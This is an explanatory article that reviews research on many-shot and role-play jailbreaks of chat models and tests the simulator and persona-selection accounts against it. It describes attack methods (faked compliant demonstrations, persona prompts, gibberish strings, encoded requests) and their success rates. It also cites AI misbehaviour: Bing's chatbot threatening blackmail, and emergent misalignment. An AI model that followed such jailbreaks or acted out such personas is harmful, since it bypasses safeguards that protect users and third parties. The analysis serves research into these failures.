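# Many-shot and role-play jailbreaks as evidence for the simulator account of language models

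## Background: chat models, in-context learning and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use only dialogue. The attacker precedes the request with conversations in which an assistant behaves badly, or sets up a role-play in which the model speaks as someone other than its usual assistant. In the many-shot version, which can use hundreds of example conversations, the success rate rises smoothly with the number of examples. One explanation, the simulator account, is that a language model continues text as whatever process or character the context makes likely, and that safety training only makes one well-behaved character the default. Comparing this account with competing explanations requires some knowledge of how chat models produce text and some basic probability.

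### A chat is one long text

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

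A model gets its weights from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. In the first and longest phase, the model is trained to predict what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and web forums. A model that has had only this phase is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes a method of multiplication, and that continuing a forum thread takes some model of the people in it, including their goals and ways of writing. A stable set of such traits, as expressed in the text, is usually called a persona.

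The same procedure produces a chat when the text is formatted as one. Hugging Face, a company whose software many developers use to run openly available models, explains in its documentation page *Chat templates* that chat models, like base models, "continue a sequence of tokens". A program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for standing instructions. A template then joins the messages into a single text, with special markers to show where each turn starts and who is speaking.

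The markers are a convention learned in training, and they vary between models. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes such models drastically worse. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, a study of role labels, reports that different model families use entirely different tokens for the same role. The rules for ordering messages also vary. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) notes that the Chinese model Qwen 3's template accepts a system message anywhere in the conversation, while Qwen 3.5's accepts one only at the start.

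The model replies as the assistant because the template ends the text with the marker that opens an assistant turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead. A single system message can also change the voice of the reply. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the system message is an instruction to reply in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model answers in pirate dialect that a human can't eat any.

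The model receives earlier assistant turns as text, like the rest of the conversation. If a person writes both sides of a conversation and formats it with the chat template, the model therefore receives the same kind of sequence as it would if it had written the assistant turns itself.

### From base model to assistant

A base model can roughly imitate an assistant. Marks and colleagues recall that researchers in 2021 got one to do so by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. This made a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model's weights.

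Developers want something more reliable, so they train the model further. The standard procedure has two parts, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*). In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example conversations with good assistant replies, and training makes those replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a person or another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Helpful, accurate answers and refusals of harmful requests score well, while harmful answers score badly. "Safety training" here means this whole stage, to the extent that it turns a base model into a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests.

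Accounts of jailbreaking disagree about what this training does to the model. It might remove an ability, teach the model to refuse certain kinds of request, or make one persona much more probable than the others without removing the others. All three could look identical in an ordinary conversation.

### Learning from examples in the context

The context is all the text available to the model when it predicts the next token. In-context learning means picking up a task or behaviour from that text, with no change to the weights. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave a model sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative, but shuffled the meanings of the labels, so that good news might be labelled "negative". A model that relies on what it learned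 in training will get the first sentence wrong. After enough examples, it gives the shuffled labels because the context has made them the more likely continuation.

Each example of this kind is called a shot, or demonstration. A few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to hundreds. The number that fits depends on the context window, the maximum length of text a model can process. According to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the research by Anil and colleagues, the context window in early 2023 was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some models could process a million tokens or more. Many-shot experiments were hardly possible before that growth, so the evidence on them starts late.

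The shuffled labels also show why in-context learning can be a problem for safety. The examples overrode a habit the model had learned in training. Refusal is also learned in training, so examples might override it too.

### Jailbreaks with and without odd text

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the user, rather than someone who plants text in a web page for the model to read. Such attacks have become harder but still sometimes work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

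Many jailbreaks depend on text that no ordinary user would write. Some attackers run an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply, and the string need not mean anything to a human reader. Others put the request into a code or an uncommon language, which the model can still decipher but which may resemble nothing in its safety training. NIST calls this second weakness mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model's abilities extend to inputs that its refusals don't cover.

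Context-filling jailbreaks can leave the request in plain language and change the text before it. A many-shot jailbreak supplies many demonstrations in which the assistant complies. A role-play jailbreak describes another persona for the model to speak as. Both are interesting for the simulator account because they put a speaker into the context, whereas a meaningless string that defeats a refusal reveals little about characters.

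NIST's taxonomy does not settle why role-play jailbreaks work, though, because its entry contains two different explanations. It lists role-play under "competing objectives", a heading for cases where a model's abilities, such as following instructions, conflict with its safety goals. The same entry describes the technique as getting the model to adopt a persona.

### Negative log-likelihood

The simplest way to measure a jailbreak is to count how often it works, but counting works poorly when harmful replies are very rare. If the chance of a harmful reply rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a hundred trials will probably produce none either before or after the rise. Anil and colleagues therefore also measure the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, and report minus its natural logarithm. This negative log-likelihood (NLL) is measured in nats,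 and a lower value means the reply is more likely. An NLL of 8 nats is a probability of about 0.03%, 1 nat is about 37%, and 0 is certainty.

The NLL of a reply is easy to misread in two ways. First, it is the sum of the NLLs of the reply's tokens, so a long reply has a high value even when every token is unsurprising. A hundred tokens with a probability of 90% each add up to about 10.5 nats. Levels are therefore comparable only between replies of similar length. Second, the published figures are averages over many questions, and converting an average NLL back to a probability does not give the average probability. If the harmful reply has a probability of 90% on one question and 0.1% on another, the mean probability is about 45%, but the mean NLL is about 3.5 nats, which converts back to about 3%.

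### Power laws

In the many-shot experiments, NLL falls with the number of shots n roughly as

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K.

This is a power law. The intercept C sets the curve's height and so measures how unlikely the behaviour is with few shots. The exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls as shots are added, and K is the floor the curve approaches. With the invented values C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, every fourfold increase in shots halves the NLL.

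| Shots | NLL (nats) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

If K = 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α·log n, so a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes shows a straight line with slope −α. If K is above zero, the line flattens out.

Changes to the intercept and the exponent have very different consequences for safety. If a developer doubles C in the example from 8 to 16, the NLL reaches 1 nat at 256 shots instead of 64. If the developer instead halves α to 0.25, the NLL reaches 1 nat at 4,096 shots. Raising the intercept multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by a fixed factor, whereas lowering the exponent multiplies it by a factor that grows as the attacker aims for a lower NLL.

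### Odds and Bayes' rule

The simulator account treats the context as evidence about who is speaking, and Bayes' rule gives the way to update on that evidence. For two hypotheses, the rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. The odds after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

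Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* uses a murder as its example. If Professor Plum were the killer, the probability that he would have used a knife is 25%. For Mrs White, it is 5%. The victim was killed with a knife, so the odds on Plum go up by a factor of five. If the detective began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against Plum, and more clues turn up that are independent of each other and as strong as the knife, the probability of Plum's guilt goes from 0.1% to 0.5% after one clue, then to 2.4%, 11%, 38%, 76% and 94%.

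Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds start at −6.9, and every clue adds 1.6. A log odds of zero means an even chance. As the log odds rise steadily from this low start, the probability hardly moves at first, then climbs quickly, then levels off. Bigelow and colleagues apply the same equation to a language model, with one persona as the first hypothesis and everything other than that persona as the second. The log odds after the context equal the log odds before it plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The equation could also describe a many-shot jailbreak, with each demonstration as another clue. Experiments are needed to test whether real models follow it, and algebra to work out whether it yields a power law.

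### What counts as evidence

The same reasoning applies to the explanations themselves. *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the law of likelihood, under which a result supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on the first. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong that support is. A striking result, such as a smooth curve, favours neither the simulator account nor a rival if its probability is 90% on both. A result with a probability of 2% on one account and 0.4% on the other favours the first by five to one, even though it is unlikely on both.

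Philosophers disagree about whether it also matters that a hypothesis came before the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and guesses the hundredth. Another predicts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip, since 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. John Stuart Mill thought that predictions of this sort impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes held that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing to the support for it. In his view, people who predict usually have independent grounds for their hypothesis, and those grounds are what support it.

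In Marc Lange's variation on the coin story, the 99 flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, so it hardly matters who called them in advance, because anyone can see the pattern. Prediction seems to count mostly as a sign of something else, possibly that the theory was not fitted to noise. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober point out that a theory built around known data may fit the noise as well as the signal, which a theory that came before the data cannot have done. John Worrall argues that data used to set a theory's free parameters, the numbers it leaves open, give the theory little support.

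The power law has three free parameters, so its good fit to a smooth decline is weak evidence for any explanation of the decline. A prediction made beforehand is stronger evidence than a fit made afterwards, but only if it was specific enough to fail and the rival accounts did not also imply it. A prediction that long prompts will sometimes defeat refusals would not qualify.

Five questions give the accounts a chance to come apart:

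1. Does the simulator account imply the curve that experimenters measured, or does it merely permit it?
2. Did anyone use the account to say what would happen before the experiments took place?
3. When a model goes along with the examples, has it picked up a character or only a pattern of question and answer?
4. What does describing a character, or setting up a role-play, add to what examples do alone?
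5. Does safety training change where the curve starts, how steeply it falls, or both?

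## What the many-shot experiments found

In the first experiments on the many-shot curve, published in 2024, Anil and colleagues found that misbehaviour became steadily more likely as the number of demonstrations grew into the hundreds, and that its negative log-likelihood fell roughly as a power law. Other groups have since found a similar rise in newer models, with one partial exception. The evidence that the curve is specifically a power law is weaker than the evidence for the rise.

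### Three kinds of misbehaviour, two measures

The team used three tests. The first used harmful requests in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. A language model wrote both the requests and the harmful replies that served as demonstrations. The second used yes/no questions about malign personality traits, chiefly psychopathy, which the demonstrations answered as a person with the trait would. The third paired 568 ordinary questions, on subjects such as Cantonese opera and buying a guitar, with insulting replies.

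Only the harmful requests call for something the model should withhold. A polite answer about guitars and a rude one can contain the same information, so the insult test measures little besides the assistant's manner.

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The experiments with personality questions also used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B (70B and 7B mean 70 billion and 7 billion weights). Developers have since replaced all five models, so the rates below describe models from 2023.

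The team measured success rates by using Claude 2.0 to classify the model's answers. For harmful requests, the classifier separated refusals from potentially harmful replies, and it matched human labels about 98% of the time. It did not grade how much a harmful reply would help someone do harm. With an error rate of 2%, success rates of 1% or less are hard to tell from zero.

To measure the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the team gave the model long dialogues in which every reply was already written, and recorded the probability of each reply given everything before it. One dialogue of a hundred exchanges therefore supplies a measurement at every number of shots from 0 to 99. The team used largely the same questions and answers for all the points along a curve to reduce noise, but this also makes a smooth curve less impressive than it would be if each point came from a separate experiment.

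### Success rates

The team summarizes the attack on Claude 2.0 as not working at all with 5 shots and working consistently with 256. The detailed rates for harmful requests are less clear-cut, and they only go up to 205 shots.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
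| 32 | 3.9% | 18% | 8.2% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

At 205 shots, Claude 2.0 still gave an acceptable answer to between 27% and 61% of the requests, depending on the category. The longest prompts in this test were nearly 70,000 tokens, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau up to that length. Three of the columns support this. Discrimination is doubtful, because it rises only about three percentage points in the last step. The unrounded rates are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 questions per category, so the rise would be eight questions.

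Insults took far fewer examples than harmful requests. Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than 50% of the time at around 8 shots and more than 90% at 256, so the claim that five shots do nothing fits the harmful requests better. On the personality questions, about 128 shots brought every model tested close to 100%, although Llama 2's 4,096-token context window limited how many shots it could be given.

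A separate group within the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The most successful method HarmBench's developers had tried on that model reached 2%. The replication makes it less likely that the original result came from a programming error or a quirk of the questions, but it involved the same team and the same model. The main experiments relied on private code, data and models, so outsiders could not rerun them exactly. The study also reports no error bars.

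Claude 2.0 was much easier to draw into insults than into giving instructions for a crime. It may have been closer to rudeness in the first place, or each rude example may have moved it further. Success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Fitting a power law is an attempt to do so, with the intercept measuring the starting point and the exponent measuring the effect of added examples.

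### How well the power law fits

In the power law NLL = C·n^(−α) + K, the intercept C is the curve's height above its floor K at one shot. The formula fails at zero shots because n^(−α) becomes infinite, so C is only a proxy for how the model behaves without examples.

The measured curves also start with a bend: the models in the personality test settle into a straight line on logarithmic axes only after enough shots. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues therefore try a bounded power law,

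NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K.

Here n_c is the number of shots around which the curve bends. The curve is almost flat well below n_c and behaves like an ordinary power law well above it. At zero shots its value is finite, C + K. This version fit the personality results more closely at small n, though the team concedes that this may be simply because it has one more adjustable parameter.

The personality questions give the best evidence for a power law of either kind. The answer is a single word, so K can be close to zero and the NLL converts directly into the probability of that answer. The plot's vertical axis also runs from 10 nats down to a ten-thousandth of a nat, and a curve that stays straight over several powers of ten rules out many alternatives. For instance, an NLL that fell by a fixed number of nats with every doubling would soon drop below zero, which is impossible.

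Free-text replies are much weaker evidence. Their NLL adds up over many tokens, so the values for harmful requests lie roughly between 400 and 560 nats. Even 400 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10^174. Yet at 64 shots, the largest number in that plot, Claude 2.0 complied with 14% to 37% of the requests. This is possible because the NLL measures the probability of only one wording, and a model that is certain to comply can still word its reply in countless ways. For the same reason, K cannot really be zero here. If it were, enough examples would make the model produce one exact text every time.

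The narrow range is a further problem. If a curve falls from 560 nats at one shot to 400 at 64, a power law through those two points differs by at most about 7 nats between them from a steady fall of about 27 nats per doubling. Many smooth curves would look straight on a log-log plot over this range. The team notes that the four categories of harmful request have similar exponents despite their different content, but similar exponents are not very informative over so narrow a range.

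Some of the fall may also have nothing to do with misbehaviour. One model wrote all the demonstrations, and a reader of 60 replies by the same writer gets better at guessing the 61st, whatever it is about. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, make a related objection to the NLL, which is that it tends to fall as the context gets longer anyway. That objection is weaker for the personality test, where the model only has to predict a yes or a no.

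### How a smooth curve produces a sudden jump

Kim and colleagues found that on Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL of harmful replies fell steadily with more shots, while the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range of shot counts.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the bad answers to a set of yes/no questions follow the power law with α = 0.5 and K = 0, and the software always outputs the likelier answer instead of drawing one at random. The output flips when the bad answer becomes more than 50% likely, which corresponds to an NLL of 0.69. With C = 8, that happens at 134 shots. Real questions differ, so suppose C varies evenly from 6 to 10 across the set. The first question then flips at 75 shots and the last at 209.

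| Shots | Mean NLL (nats) | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 74 | 0.93 | 0% |
| 209 | 0.55 | 100% |

The answers showed no change for 74 shots and then changed completely, although most of the fall in NLL came before the first bad answer. However, Kim and colleagues set their software to pick the most likely token each time, which makes such jumps sharper.

Drawing answers at random makes the jump less abrupt but doesn't remove it. Bigelow and colleagues show that if likelihoods grow as a power law, the log odds of a behaviour rise in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples. The rate of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and it also appears to rise suddenly when plotted against the logarithm of N.

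Kim and colleagues conclude that the NLL is an unreliable measure of an attack, and they are right if the goal is to predict how often an attack of a given length will produce a harmful reply. The NLL is more useful for explaining why examples work, because it changes long before any harmful reply appears. But a published average can't be used to estimate the success rate, because it corresponds to the geometric mean of the probabilities, which can be very low if the model is very unlikely to give a harmful reply to even a few of the questions.

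### Larger models

Anil and colleagues also compared five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given likelihood of misbehaviour, and the power laws fitted to them had larger exponents. The team found this worrying because, if each additional example has more effect on a larger model, its vulnerability relative to smaller models grows with the length of the prompt.

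An appendix to the same study complicates the result. The team fitted formulas to the results of models from an older family, with up to 52 billion weights, on a truthfulness quiz and school mathematics problems. The formula that worked for these harmless tasks has the same exponent for every model size, and only its floor is lower for larger models.

A difference in floors can easily be mistaken for a difference in exponents. With C = 8 and α = 0.5 again, going from 1 to 256 shots lowers the NLL from 8 to 0.5 for a large model with K = 0, and from 9 to 1.5 for a small model with K = 1. On logarithmic axes, a straight line between the end points has a slope of −0.5 for the large model but only −0.32 for the small one, although their exponents are identical.

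This calls for caution about the claim that larger models learn bad behaviour faster. It does not overturn the finding about misbehaviour, since the team reports that the formula with a shared exponent failed on the psychopathy questions. Larger models also reached a given NLL with fewer examples, whichever formula is right.

### Replications on newer models

The closest replication is *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025). It is not wholly independent, because Panickssery had also worked on the original study and the insults came from that study's data. But the model tested, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, is from a different developer, and anyone can download it. Ackerman and Panickssery used up to 48 shots on insults and on three sets of harmful requests, with 100 target questions each, and had two other language models judge whether the replies were appropriate.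 The table gives the share judged inappropriate, as a range where the two judges differed.

| Test | 0 shots | 4 shots | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96–97% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5–8% | 4–7% | 44–46% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% | 6–7% | 29% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1–2% | 3% | 21–22% |

The longest prompt had 28 shots for the third set of requests and 48 for the others. As with Claude 2.0, a handful of examples had little effect for harmful requests but a considerable effect for insults.

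Ackerman and Panickssery also report a power law. They divide the NLL by the number of tokens, which makes long and short replies easier to compare but makes the slopes very small. For insults, the slope on logarithmic axes is −0.013, even though the behaviour changes almost completely. Most words in a rude reply are probably easy to predict after a rude opening, so the average hides a large change in the few words that set the tone. With slopes this small, the data can confirm that the NLL falls, but not that it follows a power law.

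In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the formula more directly. They took seven Gemma and Llama models trained to follow instructions, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and filled as much of each context window as they could with examples. Their tests included three sets of personality questions, a many-shot set built from HarmBench and two ordinary reasoning benchmarks. They fitted four formulas to the probabilities: the power law, the bounded power law, an S-shaped logistic curve and a formula derived from Bayes' rule.

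The four formulas did about equally well. Averaged over the models, the typical error was between 16.0% and 16.8% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The plain power law had the largest average error. Arora and colleagues argue that curves that flatten at both ends fit real models better, which agrees with the bend the original team saw at small n. But the margin is small, and two of the formulas that beat the power law have an extra parameter.

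A better fit also does not guarantee a better forecast. The original team hoped that power laws would predict how long a prompt must be for an attack to succeed. In an experiment on small models trained from scratch on artificial data, Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest. The bounded power law described whole curves slightly better than the plain one, but its prediction error was nearly twice as large, at 11.4% against 6.2%.

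Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 requests that models had refused when no examples were present. Attack success did not rise steadily with prompt length. With an ordinary system message, attacks mostly failed until the prompt approached its maximum length. With system messages written to discourage refusal, success rose early, fell, and rose again near the maximum. The early peak may be due more to those messages than to the examples. Most of the study's other experiments also used such a message, so they don't isolate the effect of the examples.

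One of their comparisons nevertheless raises a serious question about the original result. Adding examples also lengthens the prompt, and either change could weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues varied the length of the examples so that 128, 512 or 2,048 of them filled the same space, and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the length of the prompt. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones. If this were true in general, the effect would have little to do with what the examples demonstrate, but harmful examples worked better on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, as one would expect.

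The near-zero success on Llama 3.1 8B over most of the range also seems inconsistent with the 21% to 46% that Ackerman and Panickssery measured on the same model with 28 to 48 examples. Formatting may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues describe dialogues with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery used the role markers that Llama learned in training. When they replaced those markers with invented ones, harmful replies to harmful requests almost disappeared. The demonstrations also differed, and Kim and colleagues suggest that examples from public datasets may be less effective than newly written ones. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time on the same requests.

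Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, studied models that accept images as well as text, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They report that jailbreaks succeed more often as the number of harmful demonstrations rises, and also as the ratio of harmful to harmless demonstrations rises while the total stays the same. The second result is evidence against the idea that length alone explains the jailbreaks, because prompts with the same number of examples should then succeed about equally often whatever the examples contain. Neither result establishes a power law, since almost any rising curve would fit both.

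## The simulator account and what it claims about jailbreaks

The simulator account offers a reason why demonstrations of bad behaviour should make a model more likely to behave badly. Its main ideas date from 2022, two years before the first many-shot experiments. Its proponents wanted to describe language models in general, and jailbreaks were one of several applications.

### A rule and the characters it produces

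The name "simulator" comes from a 2022 essay published under the pseudonym janus. A base model such as GPT-3 could continue a speech for one side of a dispute and, given a different opening, continue a speech for the other side just as readily. In janus's view, such a model was not an agent with goals of its own, a tool, or an oracle that answers questions, which were the kinds of AI that writers on the dangers of advanced AI had mostly imagined.

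The essay's main comparison is between a language model and the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it, but only the students can know or not know the material. Likewise, the model is a simulator, a rule for continuing text, and knowledge and goals belong to the characters, or personas, that appear when the rule runs. These personas can be as clever, foolish, kind or malicious as the people in the training text.

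In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a jailbreak shows only that a model trained on all kinds of human behaviour can produce disagreeable characters. It doesn't reveal a real self behind the polite assistant, because there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". One of their cases is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 threatened some users with blackmail and told others it loved them. The rejected lover and the AI that turns on humans to protect itself are both stock figures of fiction. A conversation that resembles the start of such a story makes the rest of the story more likely, and everything said in the conversation extends or overwrites the developer's short description of the assistant.

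Shanahan and colleagues think that "role-play" is slightly misleading, because an actor usually knows the part in advance. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chat model gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever picking an object, so each answer narrows the set of objects that still fit. If the user asks for the object at the end and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. They suggest that a model holds its character in the same way, as a set of possibilities that the conversation narrows.

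The test suits the models of 2023 better than it suits many current ones, which write hidden notes before they reply and could record an object there. It also doesn't show what happens inside the network. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents its possible characters, and they write mainly about base models.

### Inferring the author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes a bolder claim about what happens inside the model. What an author has written so far is evidence about what they will write next, so a model that predicts well should infer some of the author's beliefs and aims from the context, and those inferences should affect what it writes. Andreas claims only that models sometimes do this, and that the inferences are approximate and partial.

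Andreas's main example is an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and doesn't state the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas fixed the internal state at its average for type A articles, the model produced type A text 89% of the time.

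The network's 98% accuracy is about the best possible if each token is one statement and the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap. An O-type author then has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing all five statements from the same set and so looking like an A or a B. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner would misjudge those articles, which limits accuracy to about 98%.

But an author in this encyclopedia is only a set of statements. A network that kept track of which sets had turned up so far would do equally well, so the experiment can't distinguish inferring a character from detecting a pattern. Andreas's example from real text has a similar limit, because it involves a single attitude, which is much less than a persona. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, and found that a single unit indicated with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer was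 favourable. Setting that unit's value made the network write praise or complaint.

### The prompt as evidence

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, states the theory almost as a formula. Training gives the model a prior, a set of weights over all the processes that might have produced a text, such as a person, a novelist inventing a person, or two grandmasters playing chess. The prompt then changes these weights in a "roughly-bayesian way". Processes more likely to have produced the prompt gain weight, and the others lose it. The model's prediction for the next token is the weighted average of the predictions from all the processes.

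If the simulator account is right, even an instruction works only as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Nardo uses flattery as an example. Describing a character as smart and honest before asking her a question should improve the answer, because characters described that way tend to be right. Giving her an IQ of 9,000 should make the answer worse, because people like that exist only in fiction, where geniuses make stupid mistakes to serve the plot. Adding that the story is definitely true won't help, because that sentence is also part of the text, and fiction contains such sentences too.

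A model that simply followed its prompt would not show this reversal, so the theory makes a distinct prediction here. Nardo supports the prediction with examples but no measurements. In the same essay, he also makes forecasts about chatbots after safety training, which need to be checked against what happened later.

### The persona selection model

The fullest extension of the account to chat models is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Learning to predict text leaves a model with a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the character labelled "assistant", who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Safety training then supplies evidence about that character. Training the model to give a certain reply to a certain input shifts weight towards hypotheses under which the assistant would give that reply and away from the others. The result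 is still a distribution, so the context can change it further.

Their best-known example is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to put security holes into code, and it began to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who plants vulnerabilities unasked is more likely than other people to be malicious. If the user requests insecure code in the training examples, the same replies no longer suggest malice, and the wider misbehaviour does not appear.

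Marks and colleagues discuss many-shot jailbreaks in one sentence, describing them as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests". Their account differs slightly from the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues, in which the user coaxes the model into playing another part. For Marks and colleagues, the model still plays the assistant, but the demonstrations change its estimate of what the assistant is like. Both accounts predict much the same rise in compliance, but the difference could matter when a prompt asks the model to speak as a second, named character.

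Marks and colleagues are cautious about Anthropic's *persona selection model*. They say they are "overall unsure" how complete it is and claim no originality for its ideas. Anthropic's announcement says only that the model "might help explain" why assistants seem human.

They also exempt jailbreaks that use meaningless strings, because they doubt that the model regards an assistant as more compliant when the user types gibberish. They propose instead that such a string corrupts the model's portrayal of the assistant, much as getting a novelist drunk would change how a character behaves. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a jailbreak counts in the theory's favour if it makes sense as evidence about a character and is otherwise treated as a malfunction.

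### Three claims

These writers share a vocabulary more than a theory. Three claims run through their work, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model's output is conditional on the context.
2. The context works by shifting weight among personas.
3. Safety training mainly raises the weight of one persona and leaves the others intact.

Someone can accept claim 1 and reject the rest, or accept claims 1 and 2 but think that safety training is more thorough than claim 3 allows.

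### Claim 1: the output depends on the context

A refusal is a continuation of the text like any other. Safety training makes the opening words of a refusal very probable after the kinds of context it covered. Different text before the same request can lower that probability. If the software happens to pick the first words of a compliant reply, those words join the context and make further compliance even more likely.

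All this is true of any language model, and it applies to a meaningless string as much as to a role-play. Claim 1 therefore explains why jailbreaks are possible, but not which ones should work or how quickly.

Critics of the simulator account often say that it only restates the training objective. One uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Predicting that AlphaZero will choose the move most likely to win only describes what its training rewarded. The critic considers it equally uninformative to predict that a language model will produce the most likely continuation.

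A defender of the simulator account replied that AlphaZero and base models differ in what their training rewards. AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, will not go on to play like Carlsen, because its training favoured strong moves and removed other styles. A base model's training rewards it for preserving the differences between its sources. The account therefore does exclude some systems, such as AlphaZero. The argument is weaker for chat models, because safety training also rewards some replies over others.

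Critics call the essay trivial, and janus largely agrees. Looking back, janus described its content as mostly obvious and uncontroversial, but useful because it gave people words for things they had not noticed or could not express. In janus's view, readers who found bold claims in it had mostly misread it. If so, the essay itself can hardly settle a dispute about jailbreaks, since proponents of rival accounts have no reason to deny its content, though they do have reason to deny claims 2 and 3.

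### Claim 2: the context shifts weight among personas

Suppose a chat starts with nearly all the weight on an assistant who refuses harmful requests and a little on personas who would comply. A demonstration in which the assistant complies is much more probable if a compliant persona is speaking than if the refusing one is. By Bayes' rule, each such demonstration moves more weight to the compliant personas. When the real request arrives, the chance of a harmful answer is roughly their combined weight. A role-play prompt can shift the weights by describing a persona instead of giving samples of its speech.

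Compliance could also rise because the model has learned a pattern, without simulating a character. Human traits tend to go together, so the two explanations should predict different behaviour in situations that no demonstration covers. After fifty insulting replies, a model that is simulating a nasty person should also give nastier advice about lending money to a friend, while a model that has only learned to attach an insult to each answer should leave the advice itself unchanged.

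Training experiments have produced this sort of spillover, such as emergent misalignment. But a commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Had training on insecure code caused no wider misbehaviour, its defenders could have said that most insecure code comes from careless, well-meaning programmers. Marks replied that the code was too blatant for that reading. Marks also argued that the proper comparison is with the same model before the extra training, so malice should rise if malicious people are more common among those who write such code than among people in general, even if they are not the majority.

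Both had a point, and the commenter conceded that another experiment was harder to explain away. A model trained to use archaic bird names went on to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. The commenter still wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

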